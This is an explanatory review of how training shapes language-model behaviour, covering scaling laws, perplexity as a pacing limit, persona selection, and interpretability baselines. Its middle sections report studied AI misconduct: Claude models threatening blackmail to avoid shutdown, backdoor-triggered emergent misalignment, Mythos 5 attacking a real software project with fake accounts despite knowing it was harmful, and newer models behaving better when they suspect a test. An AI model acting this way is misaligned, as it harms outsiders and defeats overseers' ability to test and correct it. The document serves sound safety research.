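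In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results to check how often researchers can predict task scores from loss. A simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. In others, scores jumped, fluctuated or got worse as loss fell. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could change the trend completely. Developers can therefore use these trends for some familiar tasks, but cannot assume that a new task will follow one.

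### Why equal performance can hide different solutions

Two models can also have the same loss and different abilities. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares AI development to industrial chemistry. Chemical engineers control the ingredients and conditions to make a known product, while AI developers control the data and architecture to reach a predictable loss without knowing exactly what properties the model will have. Part of the reason is underspecification, meaning the training data does not determine a unique solution. Many settings of the weights can give equally low loss, and some solve the problem in different ways. The resulting networks agree on familiar inputs but may differ on unfamiliar ones.

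For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same data and differed only in random details of training. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", and nobody could have told from the ordinary scores which copies would do better.

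Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training may even prefer a worse solution for a time. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. For large amounts of data, this learner's preference for a simple solution over a complex one is approximately

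preference = (λ_complex − λ_simple) × ln n − (L_simple − L_complex) × n

where n is the number of training examples, L is a solution's loss and λ measures its complexity. A positive result means that the learner prefers the simple solution. The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly with n, while the second rewards accuracy and grows in proportion to n.

Suppose the simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while the complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the preference for the simple solution is 40 × 9.2 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 268, so it wins despite its higher loss. With 100,000 examples, the preference is 40 × 11.5 − 1,000 = −540, so the complex solution wins. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples. If the developers intended the complex solution, too little data may produce the simple one even if all the data is correct, which matters greatly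 if the data is supposed to shape a model's conduct.

The theory applies to the idealised learner, but real training adjusts one set of weights step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how real networks develop. Their more general argument does not depend on the theory. The BERT experiment shows that developers need more than a model's performance in familiar situations to know how it will behave in new ones.

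### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which is calculated from loss, as a common measure for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

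The proposal has a sensible basis. Models soon get nearly full marks on most benchmarks, which then stop measuring progress, but loss has remained informative, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI supported its case by publishing the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation; 0.91 for GPT-4; and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which.

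That uncertainty is a serious weakness in a safety limit. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. We can identify past thresholds from the history of OpenAI's models, but that history doesn't give us a rule for finding the next one.

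The published figures also show how quickly a trend can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, not to release date. A trend over time lasts only as long as companies keep improving their methods and adding resources at the same pace.

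Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Although he had helped discover scaling laws, he opposed relying on loss alone as a limit. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers to problems in areas such as science and programming.

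Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss and very different scores. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The losses come from OpenAI, so the objection does not depend on a rival to measure them. Pachocki had already conceded the general point, and it was one reason he wanted other measurements as well.

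Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the number. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his view that a change in training methods might worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, so companies could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice. For example, suppose a developer multiplies all of a model's probabilities by 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over every token in its vocabulary. The loss rises by about 0.22, more than the improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, but the model's most likely next token never changes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a more extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some tokens in the test text a probability of zero. They expect auditors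 to notice such crude tricks but worry about subtler ones.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, he considers this riskier, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The last two objections are about what happens when someone acts on a regularity. Loss and capability moved together while companies were trying to improve both, but a limit would give companies a reason to separate them. Forcing a formal tone in the earlier chatbot example failed in a similar way, because the tone had gone with refusal only as long as nobody interfered with it. Lower loss does help make models more capable, so the relation is partly causal, but it is unclear how much of it would remain under a limit.

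In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models released over 18 months and calculated how their capability scores would have changed if their perplexity had stayed the same. The scores would still have risen by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models. If the result also applies to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially because companies under a limit would put more effort into other methods. The estimate barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which weakens the suspicion that such figures merely reflect recent models' extra training on code.

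Slowing progress to half speed would still be a large effect for one simple rule. Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support the proposal despite its faults. They think an independent organisation could easily create a shared test for all companies, and the rule could be improved as people found ways round it. They are more worried that companies would keep inventing better training methods during the slowdown, then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken. Kaplan wants to combine loss with measures of a finished model's capabilities, ability to evade monitoring and contribution to AI research. The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki never proposed perplexity as the only measure. The figures support using loss as one of several indicators, with outside auditors.

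### A mechanics of learning

Scaling laws describe how loss changes without fully explaining why. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that would explain such patterns, and they compare it to mechanics in physics. It would predict averages and other overall quantities during training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Researchers outside computer science also want such a theory. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, report on a workshop of mathematicians and physical scientists who called for a "Science of AI". They point out that engineers could make full use of steam power only after research into thermodynamics.

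Cohen and colleagues found one regularity of the kind that such a theory would explain, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). It concerns the step size η in the learning rule. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss, one correction changes the distance x from the bottom to

new x = (1 − η × s) × x

where s is the curvature of the valley. With η = 0.01 and s = 150, the new distance is −0.5x, so the weights overshoot but end up closer to the bottom. With s = 250 it is −1.5x, and they end up further away. The boundary is s = 2/η, or 200 in this case. Cohen and colleagues measured the steepest curvature during training and found that it usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value, while the loss continued to fall unevenly. When they chose a different η, the curvature settled near the new boundary. This is a quantitative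 rule that survives a deliberate change, although they established it for the simplest learning rule, and companies train language models with more complicated ones.

Theory has also given developers some practical control. The best step size normally changes with the size of a model, so developers had to search for it again or guess. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to scale a network's starting weights and step sizes so that the best settings stay nearly the same at every size. They found good settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published version of the same size, and the search took only 7% as much compute as the final training run.

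Developers can use these results to control training, but not to predict whether the finished model will give a sound medical answer or follow a harmful request.

### Wolfram's irregular stones

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2024) doubts that there is much more to find inside most trained networks. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he relies on computational irreducibility. A calculation is irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is reducible, because 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives 500,500 without the 999 additions. Wolfram believes that most complex calculations are irreducible, even when the rules behind them are very simple.

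Wolfram replaced neural networks with much simpler systems, grids of cells in which each cell follows one of two rules. A program switched one cell's rule at random and kept the change if the result was no worse. Repeating this many times produced grids that could do set tasks, such as creating a pattern that lasted for a chosen number of steps and then died out. Wolfram could find no concise explanation of how they worked. He compares machine learning to building a wall from irregular stones. The builder uses whatever pieces happen to fit, and their shapes need not make sense to anyone. Science can still describe "pockets" of regularity, but Wolfram does not expect them to add up to a full explanation.

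His experiments show that learning can succeed without producing anything people can understand. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the tasks were arbitrary and had little structure that a tidy solution could use. Text is full of regularities that people have described, such as grammar and arithmetic. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks reach low loss by compressing their data, and that a good way to do this is to represent the process that generated the data. Freeborn's network for adding remainders learned a general rule. But even Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs to be less clean than ordinary software, and often to resemble collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

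Wolfram's view is compatible with a mechanics of learning. A model's loss may be predictable even if much of its internal calculation has no short description, just as the pressure of a gas obeys a simple law even though the path of each molecule may be beyond prediction. Guaranteeing particular behaviour is harder. Anyone can find out what a model does with one prompt by running it, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If running the model is the only way to learn what the relevant part of it does, developers can test some of those prompts but cannot deduce what it will do with all the others.

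## Are there rules for how training shapes behaviour, and do they hold in new situations?

Developers who cannot deduce a model's behaviour from its weights can still look for rules in the behaviour itself, as ethologists do with animals and psychologists with people. Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues proposed such a science in the 2019 Nature article *Machine behaviour*. They wanted researchers to observe and experiment on the algorithms that rank news, trade shares and drive cars, including in the settings where people use them.

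"Machine Behaviour" organised the study of AI systems around four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. For a chatbot that refuses a request, the questions are what in the prompt set off the refusal, how training produced the habit, what the habit achieves for the people who build and use the chatbot, and which earlier systems it came from. The question about training matters most for control, because training is what developers can change.

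Rahwan and colleagues also pointed out that most people who studied a machine's behaviour had also built it. This is still a problem, since much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models.

### Insecure code and its side effects

Training a model on one narrow task can greatly change how it behaves on other tasks, as Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant, and trained it further on 6,000 short exchanges about programming. In each one, a user asked for code, and the reply supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

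They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of the answers expressed hostile aims, such as having AI enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

This effect did not appear in two control experiments. One trained the model on secure code. The other used the same insecure code, but the user's message explained that it was for a class on computer security. The replies contained the same flaws with or without this explanation, so the change must have depended partly on the user not having asked for them.

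In another version, the replies contained flaws only when the prompt included a certain marker. The finished model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present, but almost never when it was absent. A tester who did not know about the marker would have thought the model was safe.

This regularity is partial because most answers were still harmless, the effect was weaker in the open models the team tried, and nobody had a formula that would have predicted 20% instead of 2%. But the researchers produced the effect by changing the training data and removed it by changing the context, so the relationship is causal. A company that lets flawed code into its training data may damage the model's behaviour well beyond programming tasks.

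### A general rule about characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a rule that would explain this result. To predict text well, a language model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write, so pretraining teaches it to imitate them. Later training picks out and refines one character, the assistant that users talk to. The assistant's behaviour depends mainly on what that character is like. The three Anthropic researchers credit others with the basic idea, which goes back to at least 2022.

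To predict how a training example will affect an assistant, one asks what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, because training should make the assistant more like that character. For example, someone who slips security flaws into another person's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training an assistant to do this should make it more malicious in general.

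A strict version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about the character:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | conscientious)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious rather than conscientious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in 60% of its replies, while a conscientious one would leave one in by mistake in 2%. One flawed reply multiplies the odds by 30, which raises the probability of malice to 23%. A second raises it to 90%. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

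These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it still shows how one reply can teach different things in different contexts. Developers can use this through inoculation prompting, in which they rewrite a training prompt to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. The reply is then a sign of obedience rather than malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praising a child for real bullying teaches bullying.

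The rule also fits some stranger results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later stated that the United States had 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century. Other researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data led to a better-behaved assistant, while descriptions of malign AI led to a worse one.

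All these results existed before the rule had a name, so they support it less than a successful prediction would. But the rule does make testable predictions. For example, companies often give a chatbot confidential instructions. A developer could train the chatbot to pretend not to know them, or to say that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but only the first is a lie, so under the rule, only training on the first should make the chatbot more willing to lie about other things.

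### What would count against the rule

Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would be evidence against their account. Some such behaviour is already known. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised. People have also found near-gibberish strings that cause models to comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why any character would find them persuasive.

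They reply that the network portrays the assistant imperfectly, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may write a character who gets it wrong. This is plausible for arithmetic errors, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour counts as a faulty portrayal, few observations can count against it. A fair test would require specifying in advance which failures are due to limited ability.

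A more serious threat would be goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray a character who knows about them and lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives its users although no character is lying, so a developer who checked only that each character was honest would miss the deception.

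One experiment suggests that the assistant's preferences can also affect how the network predicts the user's words. The researchers wrote a message in the user's voice that promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the network typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 versions of the experiment. Later training had therefore changed its predictions, although the assistant's traits may simply have carried over into the rest of the text.

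The rule may also weaken as companies keep adding more reinforcement learning, because it depends on later training mostly reusing what pretraining taught. Programs trained entirely by reinforcement learning have mastered chess and Go without imitating any human. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the rule becoming less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially, but they think it plausible that this will happen.

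### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic has used ideas of this kind to change its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that the company had found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, an AI assistant with access to a company's email discovers that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In other tests, models could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

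Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations, not tasks in which the model took actions with software tools. On such tasks, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

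They tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in the three tests:

| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
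| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of refusing almost the same temptation had surprisingly little effect. The advice examples worked far better, even though the AI only discusses a dilemma that the user faces. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of many kinds of misconduct. Training on near-copies lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

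A commercial model showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Such training can therefore leave testers worse off, because it removes the test result that would have warned them while much of the misbehaviour remains.

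With both the advice examples and the near-copies of the test, the quality of the reasoning in the replies made most of the difference to the test score. The experiments therefore give more support to training on well-reasoned replies than to training on situations unlike the test. To produce the advice examples, Claude drafted a reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. With the near-copies, adding ethical reasoning to the replies lowered the rate from 15% to 3%.

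The same study found that models can learn from text that contains no example of the task. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations rather than blackmail. This roughly fits the persona selection model, since the stories change what kind of character an AI is likely to be.

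These rules have passed some intervention tests, in which researchers changed the training and measured the result. It is less clear how far the rules extend. Most experiments used older and smaller Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why some methods work. They also do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

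### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Finding a good training method takes many attempts, and AI agents can make them quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety training. Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again.

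The study measures success by how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For instance, a method that raises a safety score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes three quarters of the gap. The agents also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, since a model that refuses every request would score well on many safety tests.

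Chen and colleagues tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not been optimizing for, in long conversations where another AI probed the model, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over in all three cases. This is better evidence than a high score on the original tests, because in the work on Claude Sonnet 4, training on near-copies of a test had failed this kind of check.

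Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that started from their own. However, the task suited the agents because it gave them a clear score and quick feedback, and eight hours is a short time for a person to plan research. The comparison also did not test whether people or agents are better at noticing a failure that nobody has described.

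The study's title states that limit by referring only to "well-characterized" failures. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits the qualification from its title. However, its text calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and explains that the agents worked on common failures for which people had already built benchmarks, including three for privacy violations.

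### Why good behaviour may not spread

Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, was less hopeful in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said that when the company tries to shape Claude's character, the change frequently appears only in a narrow range of contexts. This is a judgement, with no success rate that outsiders can check, but Lindsey has access to the models and an interest in the rule being right.

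Lindsey's view seems hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of bad training affected behaviour far too widely. The account of characters offers a possible explanation. Few decent people secretly put flaws in someone's code, so each example is strong evidence about the character. Refusing to blackmail someone in an obvious moral test is much weaker evidence. A character who is good everywhere would refuse, but so would one who is good only in stories about blackmail, so even ten thousand refusals cannot favour the first over the second. A reply that explains why blackmail is wrong gives reasons that also apply elsewhere, which may be why adding ethical reasoning helped.

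This explanation was developed after the results were known, and it can't be used to calculate how far the effects of a particular kind of training will spread, so developers still have to test for that. Kutasov's team and the automated researchers both began their successful work with a failure that someone had already identified and learned to measure. The held-out tests showed that a fix could work on new examples of that failure, and sometimes on related failures, but someone had to think of those tests too.

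### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately connected them to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The testers had not planned to measure this behaviour. Nine of the ten cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the attempts, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

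The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get in through a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted. Anthropic had used the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* in every commercial model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 had presumably received that training.

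During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated person and part of the exercise. If it attacked only because of this mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident without internet access:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, from just before the attack.
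2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.
3. In some runs, they let the model continue the task, while a separate program invented realistic responses to its actions.
4. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

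Once Mythos 5 had about four of the 16 pieces of extra information, it answered more often than not that an attack would break the rules and harm someone. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even when it had all 16.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The plain prohibition gave much more control than correct information about the victim, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an action that could harm people.

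Psychologists have found a similar gap between what people say and what they do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. A developer who tests a chatbot's values only by asking about them risks misjudging how it will behave.

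Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and behaviour in only three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company. The researchers call this "motivated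 reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they couldn't confirm this because they had no details of the training.

To see whether the behaviour occurred elsewhere, they built a test with 100 simulated scenarios and ran it on eight models. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not:

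| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
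| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see a workable way to attack. In the replay of the original incident, where the attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 often went ahead while Opus 5.5 did not, a difference that their equal scores did not predict. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

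AISI's test lets developers measure a previously unexpected failure, and Anthropic's newer models do far better on it than Mythos 5. Better training may be the reason, but the newer models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. Models that suspected a test generally did not attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models believed that nobody was testing them.

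## How can researchers tell a real regularity from an artefact of their methods?

A pattern in an experiment's results may come from the model or from the way researchers studied it, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's newer models shows. Similarly, some methods for studying models' internals produce an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. Biologists and neuroscientists faced this problem first, and some asked how well their methods would work on machines that engineers already understood.

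### A radio and a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists studying a radio with the methods they use on cells. They would buy many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them, and note which damaged parts went with which faults. They might discover that a radio falls silent without the wire from its battery, but this would not show them how it turns a broadcast into sound. Lazebnik thought people understood a system when they could repair a broken one.

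Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a real device, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. They used a simulation that tracked all 3,510 of its transistors, which are tiny switches. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each result:

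| Method | Result | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some seemed essential to a single game | They perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition |
| Compare activity with screen brightness | A few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel | They had no direct role in setting it |
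| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the calculation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past activity | Some correct links between regions | It missed one real influence and reported a false one |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | It did not show how the chip carries out instructions |

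Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of a few others stopped only one game, so an incautious researcher might have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". That researcher could have predicted correctly that removing it would stop Donkey Kong, but would have been wrong about what it did, and the prediction would probably have failed for other games.

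Jonas and Kording's chip simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, so more data would not have helped. This is a warning for AI researchers, who also have complete records of the systems they study. But Jonas and Kording ran only the start-up of each game, which uses many operations at once. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. AI researchers can come closer to isolating a single operation by swapping activations between two prompts that differ in one respect. The study is therefore good evidence against applying standard methods without a specific question, but it does not show that better-designed experiments would fail.

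### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed related to the task.

The cause was the number of comparisons. A scanner measures the signal in thousands of places, and random noise will make some of them match the task. If researchers accept any match that would occur by chance only 5% of the time, testing 10,000 places will produce about 500 false discoveries. They can prevent this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests. AI researchers need to be even more careful. Comparing each of the 30 million features in the substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku with an unrelated property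 would produce about 1.5 million false matches at the same 5% threshold.

A network with random weights can serve as a control, because it has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of the language model BERT, and found patterns in its activations that correlated weakly with whether a review was positive or negative. They expected these correlations to disappear under a stricter threshold, but other false explanations are harder to remove.

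Other tools besides sparse autoencoders also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output, can look just as convincing after the network's weights are randomised. Methods based on interventions can have the same problem. In very small random networks, researchers have found circuits that seemed to explain the output, and Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that current methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks.

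Random networks can yield such results because they still carry information about their inputs. Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to read a property off a model's activations. The words "awful" and "superb" enter a network as different lists of numbers. Random weights scramble the difference but seldom erase it, so a probe can learn to tell the words apart. It then succeeds because of the words and its own training, even if the network has learned nothing about film reviews.

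### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Researchers can allow for this by running the same analysis on random networks and seeing whether the trained one does better. Méloux and colleagues describe the test for any method that produces a score, such as a probe's accuracy:

1. Calculate the score for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights, repeat the whole analysis and calculate the score again.
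3. Do this for B random networks, and count the number k that score at least as well as the trained one.
4. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

A small p means that a random network would rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none matches the trained network and about 0.08 if seven do. Researchers usually require p to be below 0.05, so 20 random networks can be enough.

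Méloux and colleagues used this test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe tried to read | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive (BERT) | Every layer did much better | No layer did significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech (BERT) | Probes did better | Only the middle layers did better |
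| A place's latitude and longitude (Pythia-160m, a small language model) | Even the initial representation of the name did much better | The final layers did better |

The film-review result leaves open whether BERT encodes that a review is positive. BERT's later layers had a growing advantage over the random networks, and a larger study might confirm it. But a researcher who had compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that every layer encodes this information, which the experiment could not establish.

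The trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than the comparison with guessing suggested. A probe could account for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates using the model's initial representation of their names, before any layer had processed them. Layers with random weights lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

In that experiment, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained representation of the names to find out what the layers added. Other questions need other baselines, such as a model with a single randomised layer, shuffled labels for training the probe, or a partly trained copy of the model. Méloux and colleagues consider a fully random network a low bar. Failing to beat it casts serious doubt on a finding, but a finding that beats it may still be wrong about what the trained network does.

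### Treating an explanation as an estimate

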